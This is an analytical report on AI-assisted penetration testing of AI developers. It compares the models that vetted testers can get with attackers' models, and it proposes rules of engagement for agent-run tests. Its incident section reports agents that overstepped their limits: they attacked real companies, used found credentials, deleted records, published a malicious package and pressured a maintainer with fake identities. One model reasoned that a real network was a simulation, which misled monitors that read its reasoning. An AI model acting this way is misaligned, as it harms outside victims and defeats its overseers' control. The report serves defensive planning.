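| OC1: hobbyists | Cisco Talos found beginners using commercial AI tools, with limited results | Artex or a similar harness with a cheap open model | The strongest open-weight models, and resold access to closed ones |
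| OC2: lone professionals and small groups | Several commercial AI services at once; Claude Code for weeks at a time | Artex with a DeepSeek Flash model and a competent operator | Open-weight models retrained not to refuse; stolen keys to closed models |
| OC3: major criminal groups | Check Point Research lists ransomware groups that use commercial models | Several models, a customised harness and stolen keys to pay for them | Private copies of the strongest open-weight models, with further training in hacking |
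| OC4: leading state-sponsored groups | Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 and Artex in 2026 | Private harnesses and modified open-weight models | Unreleased models from developers in their own country; stolen weights |
| OC5: the most capable states | No public evidence | Models trained or adapted for their own operations | Models stronger than any that a red team can buy |

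## Which AI models may legitimate red teams use, and how do they compare with attackers' models?

An attacker can download an open-weight model, or buy stolen access to a closed one, and start work the same day. A red team that stays within the law can use the open-weight models that attackers use, the ordinary versions of closed models, or the versions with fewer refusals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve for security workers they have vetted. All three companies set up or rebuilt their programmes for vetted users during 2026, and the conditions of these programmes largely determine which testers can use the strongest models to test an AI developer.

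### How safeguards obstruct authorised tests

A closed model's trained refusals and its provider's filters can each stop a legitimate test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a publicly known flaw. When a user asked for a program to demonstrate the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for vetted users wrote it. Penetration testers spend much of their time trying things on live servers, but when the user asked to try the program on one, the vetted version also refused. Only a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went ahead.

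The safeguards hindered covert exercises even more. OpenAI still blocked GPT-5.5 from helping vetted users with stealth, credential theft or keeping access to a machine after a break-in, all of which a red team needs to imitate a patient spy.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) found that AI agents help red teams reach their objectives much faster, but ran into new guardrails on Claude in April. By August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

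Better filters would solve only part of the problem, because a tester and a thief can send identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone who has stolen it. An agreement between the tester and the client makes a test legitimate, but the provider isn't a party to that agreement, and a thief could paste a forged one into the conversation. Adversary emulation makes testers and thieves even harder to tell apart, because a team that imitates a criminal group well will make the same requests as the group.

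Providers have therefore started to vet the user as well as the request. Vetting shows who someone is and what work they do, but not whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to an attack on it. This is one reason providers still monitor approved users.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted users and planned to expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up. All are American, and most are banks or large technology and security companies. SpecterOps is the only one known mainly for imitating attackers.

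GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for offensive testing and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models carried out requests for advanced attack work:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
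|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference because it removed the filters but not the model's trained refusals. OpenAI designed the test to measure how often the models respond, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* presents the figures as a measure of their hacking ability.

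Even a moderate refusal rate can make a long attack unlikely to finish. If an attack needed ten such requests and refusals were independent, GPT-5.6-Cyber would carry out all ten about 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5-Cyber about 0.4 per cent. In practice, most steps are less sensitive than those in OpenAI's test, and a tester can rephrase a refused request or do the step by hand, but an agent working overnight has nobody to do this for it.

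A more permissive model isn't necessarily better. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A red team might reasonably use the general model to read code and the specialised one to carry out attacks.

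By late November 2026, OpenAI had newer models to place in the tiers, and it kept full safeguards on the strongest general models for Blue users.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
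| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A red team therefore needs Red approval to make much use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over AISI's hardened network in every run. Even with approval, the team gets a more restricted model than AISI did, because some safeguards still apply to Red users.

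GPT-6 Cyber is harder to get. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking abilities Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it first to a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do if misused. OpenAI plans to offer it to all Red customers eventually. Until then, an organisation needs Red approval, separate approval for the model and a security setup that OpenAI has verified.

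Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also come from internet addresses on an allowlist. Criminals already steal keys to AI models, and the allowlist makes a stolen key much less useful. It can also complicate a test, because testers who run their harness on a machine inside the client's network may have to route its requests to the model through their own office.

Reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to give users or projects access, and the setting must be on when they send a request. A team that overlooked this would get ordinary refusals and might mistake them for the limits of the model, so testers should try a few sensitive requests before the test begins.

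Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, though a few have Red access as exceptions. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals, so freelance testers' access has narrowed as the models have become more capable.

An ordinary Daybreak approval covers only an organisation's internal work, but OpenAI also has a partner scheme for client work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps among the partners, which may use Blue or Red models in penetration tests and red-team exercises for clients. The partner keeps control of the model and can't pass access on to the client. An AI developer that wants its outside testers to use these models therefore has to check that the firm is a partner, since Red approval for internal work isn't enough.

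### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, less capable Claude models refused fewer requests from vetted security workers. In October Anthropic merged the two into a programme with three tiers. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) notes that until then only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

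Security workers who haven't joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can do little offensive testing with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

The tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5.2, but their safeguards allow different kinds of work. Penetration testing and adversary emulation require Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people in each. Specialized Access, which a test of an AI developer would seldom need, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government review applications for that tier together.

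Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what a testing firm has to prove for Red Team Access. One strong credential can be enough, such as an accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit in the firm's name for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
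- at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months

The requirements seem fairly reasonable for an established firm with five employees. A new firm could avoid the one-year rule by finding and reporting a flaw. But every applicant for Red Team Access must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic, and these measures may be expensive for a very small business.

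Firms need a second approval to work for clients, which they can request only after the first. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand was slowing those reviews in early December. It aims to decide on client work in about a week. Firms that use Claude through an outside cloud provider wait about five more working days for Mythos. A firm that applies after winning a contract could therefore wait three or four weeks, longer than many penetration tests last.

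The terms for client work also require the firm's staff to operate Claude themselves and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed, never the model's raw output. This protects the model from misuse, but an AI developer that hires the firm can't read the agent's transcript to judge how thoroughly it searched. The developer could ask the staff to write a log of which systems the agent examined and which steps it failed to complete.

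A red team that wants to copy model weights out of a network should also check whether its AI model's safeguards will allow it. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed mass data exfiltration (removing large amounts of data from a network) among the activities that the company blocked and that users couldn't unlock through the ordinary application. OpenAI's February rules also prohibited data exfiltration. Anthropic's October list of activities banned in every tier includes extortion and denial-of-service attacks but not exfiltration. That list isn't exhaustive, so testers should get an answer in writing. If the answer is no, a person could do that step without the model, using a dummy file the same size as the weights.

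### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's programme is the least suited to red teams. In July 2026 Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, without publishing prices or selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). The Fairwind Program followed in September with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports that the programme has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms.

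Google promotes the model mainly for finding and fixing flaws in code, but Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lets partners use it for authorised threat simulation, for defensive purposes or academic research. Google runs background checks on applicants. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and can't share or resell it. The published conditions include no separate route for consultancies, so a testing firm would have to ask Google before using the model in a client's test.

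### How testers' and attackers' models compare

The table compares testers who have approval for offensive work, testers who don't, and criminals of the kind the NCSC and the FBI have described.

| | Vetted testers | Testers without approval | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2; GPT-6 Cyber for a few | Open-weight models, or closed models with full safeguards | Mostly cheap open-weight models, sometimes closed ones |
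| Refusals | Some remain; GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced requests | Very frequent on closed models, few on many open ones | Few, and fewer after retraining |
| Cost | $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written for GPT-6 Cyber | About $1 for a long run with a cheap open model | The same, or nothing with stolen keys |
| Delay | Weeks for a first approval, then little | None for open-weight models | None |
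| Logging | The provider monitors use and usually keeps data | None by the provider if the testers run the model themselves | The same for open models; stolen accounts leave records |
| Geography | Foreign firms take part, but American ones often had access first | Few limits | None that criminals respect |

Cost is unlikely to have much effect on which models red teams use. At the price OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Cyber, an agent that reads ten million new tokens and writes one million costs $300, or five hours of a professional's time at the rate in the Stanford comparison. A consultancy could pay for dozens of such runs out of the fee for one substantial test. The price would matter most to independent researchers, who can't apply for the model.

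Criminals avoid logging because it could identify them to the police. Testers don't have that concern, but logging could break a promise to a client that no other company will see its secrets.

### Does gating leave honest testers worse equipped than criminals?

Those who think so can point to the 1.5 per cent completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who follows the rules and uses only ordinary closed models is clearly worse off than a criminal with an open-weight model that rarely refuses.

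But honest testers can download the same open-weight models, so a small firm without any approval can roughly match a typical Artex user's AI within a day. Gating leaves the firm worse equipped only if something else keeps it from using open models, such as a client's ban on Chinese software or a lack of staff who can run a model privately.

Criminals have some advantages that a law-abiding firm can't copy, such as using stolen accounts at no cost and training a model on stolen data. A criminal who broke into an approved firm might also be able to use its less restricted models, despite the allowlist. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and most attackers don't seem to need that access.

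The complaint was stronger in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was sharing Mythos Preview with only about 50 organisations and most testers could not apply for it. Since October, any testing firm that meets the requirements has been able to apply for Anthropic's strongest models. For established firms, the main problems with gating are now delay and the refusals that remain after approval.

### Do vetted testers have better models than almost any attacker?

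The security consultancy NCC Group takes the opposite view, that defenders broadly have access to better AI. It reasons that attackers must take great care not to expose themselves, whereas defenders can more easily use the most capable models. The argument fits NCC Group's own position, since the company is one of OpenAI's partners.

The claim is probably true of the models themselves. A team with Red approval can use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, and attackers aren't known to have anything comparable. Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how the model usually performs. Running GPT-6 Cyber and the attackers' favourite DeepSeek model against the same defended network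 would be a much better test.

The advantage doesn't last long. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, so a firm that waits one month for approval would lead by three to six months. A Red customer that gets GPT-6 Cyber two months after the first group would lead by two to five months. Testers can keep the lead only by getting each new model soon after its release, and OpenAI has released four Cyber models since April.

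Leading states and insiders may have AI at least as capable as a red team's. States could have private models or stolen weights. Insiders are a particular concern for AI developers because an employee may be able to use the company's unreleased models, possibly with few safeguards. An outside red team using GPT-6 Cyber might then have weaker AI than the engineer it is imitating. The developer could fix this by giving the testers access to the internal model.

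Even defenders who have the better model may be less free to use it. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, since a mistake could disrupt the systems they protect. Martin reported that Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

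Chismon's argument is about defending systems, not about who can get which model. Giving every defender GPT-6 Cyber wouldn't solve the problem he describes, so his argument doesn't support the complaint about gating, although people could easily cite it that way.

Red teams can automate most of an attack but may need a person's approval for steps that could break a live system. If there were 50 such steps and each approval took ten minutes (invented figures), approvals would add more than eight hours to GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours on AISI's network, and much more if nobody were awake to give them. Vetted testers could therefore attack more slowly than a criminal even with a better model.

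### Which testers each claim fits

Large consultancies are the best example of testers with better models than almost any attacker has. Many are OpenAI partners, and they already have the background checks and managed devices that providers require. They may struggle to give all their testers access, however. Anthropic's limit of 75 people is plenty for one test, but a firm with several hundred testers would have to choose who gets access. An AI developer that hires such a firm should ask whether the people assigned to its test have access to the model and have practised with it.

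Access varies more among small firms. A specialist firm with a public record of finding flaws can qualify for Anthropic's programme as easily as a large consultancy, and OpenAI gave some of its first grants to Calif and Trail of Bits, which specialise in research on software flaws. A new firm with no accreditation may have to rely on open-weight models for its first year, which would leave it about as well equipped as ordinary criminals and worse equipped than its larger competitors. Freelancers who do offensive work are in a similar position, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts their applications for the relevant tier.

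If only partner firms can use the strongest models, AI developers may all hire testers from the same few firms. A small firm using an open-weight model might offer a useful second opinion, because it would more closely resemble today's typical attacker.

Firms outside the United States had more reason to complain before October, when they couldn't get Mythos 5.1. Their access now depends more on their size and reputation. OpenAI's partners include the British firm NCC Group and the French firm Capgemini, and Anthropic accepts CHECK, the British government's accreditation for testing firms, as proof of a firm's work. An established British consultancy may therefore find it easier to get access than a new American one. But American companies got several of these models first, and a delay of a few months can eliminate most of a tester's lead over open-weight models.

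The European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 for access to advanced AI models for security work. It would help testing firms most if it led to a single European approval that every provider accepted and that covered work for clients. At present, a firm has to prove itself separately to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies control the models, so a European approval would help testers little unless the companies agreed to accept it soon after each release.

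## How should rules of engagement change when an AI agent does the testing?

Rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how and when, and how to stop a test. The client's signature authorizes work that would otherwise be a crime. The template that Scarfone and colleagues published in 2008 covers the systems in and out of scope, the testing hours, the permitted methods, the network addresses the testers will use, whom to call if something breaks, and the grounds for halting.

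Such agreements always have gaps, which testers fill with judgement. Suppose a company permits attacks on everything under its web address, but one login page there turns out to run on a supplier's server. A person would probably stop and phone the client, if only because a mistake could get them fired or arrested, neither of which can happen to an AI agent. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic found that the model almost never questioned whether the company was in scope.

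### Tests that hit real companies

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed intrusions that took place in May. AISI's *Incident Report* covers agents that misbehaved in the institute's own tests in late July.

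| Model | Outcome for outsiders | Did the model stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | No; it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked one company, taking credentials and user data and deleting records | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | No |
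| Anthropic research model | Probed about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Yes, once it concluded that the company was real |
| Gemini | Entered three companies' systems; Google reports no damage | Yes, according to Google |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs; no known harm | No; staff shut down the runs |

In the most serious of AISI's cases, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports the Meta case.

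In OpenAI's best-known case, unlike in the others, the models broke out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. But of the three victims in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. A client therefore can't count on outsiders to complain if a test strays into their systems.

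The models in these tests ran without some or all of their providers' filters against hacking. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Vetted red teams get models with fewer of these filters, which makes the models useful for testing but also removes a barrier that could stop them from straying outside the test's scope.

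### Faulty setups and reckless models

The organisations describe much the same causes. The agents could reach the internet, by mistake in most cases and by design at AISI, so that they could download tools. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. In tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address. Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene early. AISI's agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but the alert came only on the 28th, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it.

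All of Anthropic's and Google's incidents, and one of OpenAI's, happened in tests run or built by one company, Irregular. Counting the AI developers involved therefore overstates how many separate setups failed, although several models exploited the faults. Irregular has since fixed the known faults.

Agents also tended to go out of bounds when they couldn't complete the task as intended. Opus 4.7 and the research model both had trouble reaching their fictional targets before they turned to real ones. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds when they had everything they needed to complete the task.

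This cause is the most worrying one for an AI developer that wants an agent to test its live network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they set it. A red team can't do that, because its job is to find out whether a way in exists. If the developer's defences are good, the agent may spend days with no permitted route to its goal, and that is when it is most likely to attack an unprotected supplier outside the permitted scope.

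The companies disagree about how much to blame the models. Google does not attribute Gemini's behaviour to misalignment, that is, to the model's own tendencies. Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to an operational failure, but changed its view in September. It now thinks its models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Anthropic based the new view partly on experiments in which it restarted the models midway through the incidents and changed what they saw. When it gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that its target was real was unambiguous. Anthropic also simulated a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of attempts, and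 two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent.

Before the newer models did anything harmful, they always wrote that they thought the environment was simulated, and they were right. On a live network, the testers would tell the agent that everything is real, which might make it more careful. But Mythos 5 had correctly recognized the real internet and then reasoned itself into believing it was simulated, so a red team shouldn't rely on a written scope alone. AISI's agents had a written scope that, according to OpenAI (2026), identified the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't cover how they could use the internet.

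### OpenAI's scope test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test to measure whether it does. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the test, which gives the model a hard assignment and surrounds it with supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a breach of scope. GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided attacking them in 94.49 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93 per cent. When OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment, it saw no breaches by GPT-6 Cyber.

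Even at a breach rate of 0.07 per cent per run, a long programme of tests has a substantial chance of causing a breach. If runs are independent and the rate holds, the chance of at least one breach is about 7 per cent in 100 runs and 50 per cent in 1,000 (1 − 0.9993^1000). With GPT-5.6 Cyber, the chance would be 43 per cent after ten runs. RAND recommends continuous penetration testing from SL3 upwards, and a developer that started 20 runs a day would reach 1,000 in about seven weeks.

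The zero is encouraging, but the true rate could still be above zero. If OpenAI graded 1,400 runs with the safety instructions, about the smallest number that could produce a figure of 0.07 per cent, seeing no breaches would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 per cent.

Rates on real networks could be lower than in the test, because real neighbouring systems are seldom set up as bait. They could also be higher, because a developer's real systems are mixed up with those of cloud providers, contractors and software suppliers, while the test has a boundary that is clear to whoever grades the run. OpenAI also based the test on a known incident, and the next agent to stray may do so in a way that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in that model's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability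 across settings.

Rates of unauthorised actions can vary widely between models. In AISI's tests, nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions (21 per cent), compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). Newer models don't always have lower rates. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's extra training may have fixed this in GPT-6 Cyber, but a red team that uses ordinary Astra shouldn't assume the 0.07 per cent figure applies.

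Runs on the same network are also not independent, because breaches may cluster around the same tempting server. For a given average breach rate, clustering makes a programme with no breaches more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also makes further breaches more likely after the first. It would therefore be sensible to pause every agent after the first breach, not just the one that caused it.

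### Who is liable when an agent strays

An agent can't be prosecuted, so any criminal case would be against the people who ran it. In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person needn't have a particular computer in mind, so a tester couldn't escape liability just because the agent chose the target. But prosecutors would have to prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised. Section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, extends to people who are reckless about the damage, but they too must know that the act is unauthorised.

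The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. A person who intentionally breaks into a computer and causes damage and loss can be guilty even if they intended neither.

A tester whose agent ignores clear instructions therefore has a reasonable defence to a criminal charge in either country. The defence would be much weaker if the tester watched the agent go beyond the agreed systems and let it continue. Legislators wrote both statutes decades before software could choose its own targets, so testers shouldn't treat the question as settled.

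Victims may also be able to sue. The American statute allows civil claims for some kinds of loss, and a negligence claim usually doesn't require intent. After the incidents of 2026, a testing firm would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent leaving its scope.

The client can authorise attacks only on systems it has the right to grant access to. Under section 17 of the British act, consent must come from someone entitled to control the access in question. An AI developer can't give permission on behalf of its cloud provider or its payroll company, so the rules of engagement should include written permission from each outside owner or list that owner's systems as forbidden.

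Model providers leave this responsibility with their users. OpenAI allows Daybreak customers to test only systems that they own or are explicitly authorised to test, and treats activity "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse. A firm whose agent exceeds its authorisation could presumably lose access to the model partway through a test and face a claim from the victim.

The contract should therefore settle who pays for which mistake. It seems fair for the testing firm to answer for what its agent does, since the firm controls it, and for the client to answer for a wrong address on the target list. The contract should also name one person responsible for checking the agent's connections before it starts. Anthropic attributes the open internet access in its first three incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until months later.

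### Limits that don't depend on the agent

AISI concluded that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries. Anthropic now wants cyber evaluations to run by default in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. A red team on a live network can't be sealed off this way, because it has to attack real systems and may have to come in from the internet. But it can route all of the agent's traffic through a gateway that the testers control, which blocks every address not on the agreed list. The testers can also download the agent's tools in advance, which removes AISI's main reason for giving agents open access.

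A gateway has two weaknesses. Many cloud customers can share one address, so the list may have to name accounts as well as addresses. And once an agent is inside the developer's network, it may be able to reach a supplier through the developer's own connections, which the testers' gateway doesn't cover. The developer would have to block those connections for the accounts and machines the agent is using, without telling the security staff whose alertness it wants to test.

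The agent still needs a clear written scope. Anthropic advises phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim can lead a model to conclude that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. For a live test, I would also instruct the agent to stop and report if no permitted route works, and give it a working command for doing so. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort its task.

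### Approval, speed and stopping

Some steps need a person's approval even when the target is in scope. Credentials are the clearest case, because a password the agent finds on the client's server may open someone else's system. Both Gemini and Mythos 5 entered real companies' systems with credentials they had found. The agent could be allowed to record a credential but not to use it until a person has established whose system it opens. Deleting or changing data should also need approval, as should changing code and messaging people outside the test. Jungco recommends human approval for the last two in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

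A person can't approve every action that AI agents take during a test. Eight agents each acting once every ten seconds (an invented rate) would take 2,880 actions an hour, and a person asked to confirm even a tenth of them would soon stop reading the requests. Limits on speed can replace some of these approvals. The agreement can cap how many agents run at once and how often they try any one system, with lower caps for old or fragile machines. A cap on the number of different targets per hour would also have given an early warning in the case of the research model, which probed about 9,000 targets.

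An automatic monitor can watch the remaining actions, provided it is given the scope and can end a run. It should judge the agent by what it does on the network and give little weight to its explanations. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

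Testers should rehearse and time the stop procedure before the test. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, since helper agents, stolen credentials and planted software can outlast it. Mythos 5's package stayed online for about an hour and ran on any machine that installed it, regardless of what the model was doing by then. To stop the test fully, testers therefore also need to cancel the agent's accounts and remove what it left behind, which they can do only with a complete record of what it did.

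### Logs, notification and insurance

A complete log also helps the client tell a test from an attack. If security staff find an intruder, one of the few managers who know about the test must be able to check within minutes whether it is the agent. Fixed network addresses and labelled accounts for the agent make this much easier. Attribution was harder at AISI, where GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and some agents used accounts created by earlier ones. The testers should store the log where the agent can't alter it, and agree separately on who may read it, since it will contain the client's secrets.

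Logs are useful only if someone searches them thoroughly. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A single red-team exercise produces far fewer records, so the testers could review all of them before writing the report.

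The agreement should set deadlines for reporting a breach. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, and OpenAI heard about it on 3 August. These delays may be understandable when investigators have many runs to review, but a victim may need to change its passwords the same day. A developer could reasonably ask testers to notify it within an hour of any suspected breach and to warn outside victims within a day.

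The testing firm should check its insurance before the test, because a policy written for human testers may not make clear whether it covers an agent that attacks a third party. The firm should get the insurer's answer in writing, and the client should ask to see it. The insurer may well want evidence of the other limits before it agrees to provide cover.

Most of these terms extend existing practice. Scarfone and colleagues already wanted halting criteria and an incident procedure. The NCSC's general advice on penetration testing asks clients to keep a technical contact available, and if an agent works overnight, that contact has to be awake then too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse responded to AISI's incident by calling for real-time oversight and clear response plans, and warned that detection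 after the fact would not be enough. Anthropic's practices are more detailed, but the company wrote them for model evaluations and was still developing a version for partners who use Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

### What the limits cost

Criminals don't use gateways, wait for approval or leave suppliers alone, so every limit makes the test less realistic, though some do so much more than others. Logging, insurance, notification and a rehearsed stop barely reduce realism. Speed limits reduce it more, particularly if the developer wants to know whether its staff can react to an intrusion that lasts less than three hours, like the fastest ones the FBI has described. Approvals have a similar effect, although a firm can shorten the delay by paying people to work in shifts.

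Confining the agent to agreed systems limits the test the most, because it rules out the routes through suppliers and other outsiders that a real attacker might well choose. If a red team under these rules finds no way to the model weights, the developer has learned only about routes through the systems on the list. The report should therefore include every step that the gateway blocked or a person refused. A refused request to use a supplier's password may be the most valuable finding in the test, since an attacker who found the same password would use it.

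The testers can also find out where a refused step would have led. If the agent asks to enter a supplier's system to get an engineer's login details, the client can refuse but give it an equivalent account, so the test continues as though the step had worked. For steps that might crash a live service, the client could build an isolated copy and let the agent attack it without speed limits or approvals. A copy is expensive and never quite matches the original, so it makes most sense for the few systems closest to the model weights.

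## What happens to a client's secrets when testers use AI?

An AI developer that hires a red team gives it information that would be valuable to a thief. At SL3, the team receives the system's design, its source code and employees' credentials, and it soon adds a list of unfixed weaknesses. Testing firms have always had to guard this material, but if their agent uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, they also send much of the material to that provider.

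To choose its next step, the agent has to send the model part of the network map, the code it has just opened or a server's reply. It also sends data nobody planned to share, such as a password from an old settings file. The client can't list this data in advance, so it needs to know what happens to everything the agent reads.

### Who can read the data, and for how long

OpenAI doesn't train its models on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees. But by default it keeps logs of requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse. It can keep them longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the same 30-day period for its Mythos-class models from June 2026, on every platform that offers them.

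| Where the data goes | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| The testing firm's machines | The firm's staff | As long as the contract allows |
| OpenAI's misuse logs | Automated monitors, and staff who review suspicious activity | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Files the agent uploads to OpenAI | OpenAI's systems | Until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set |
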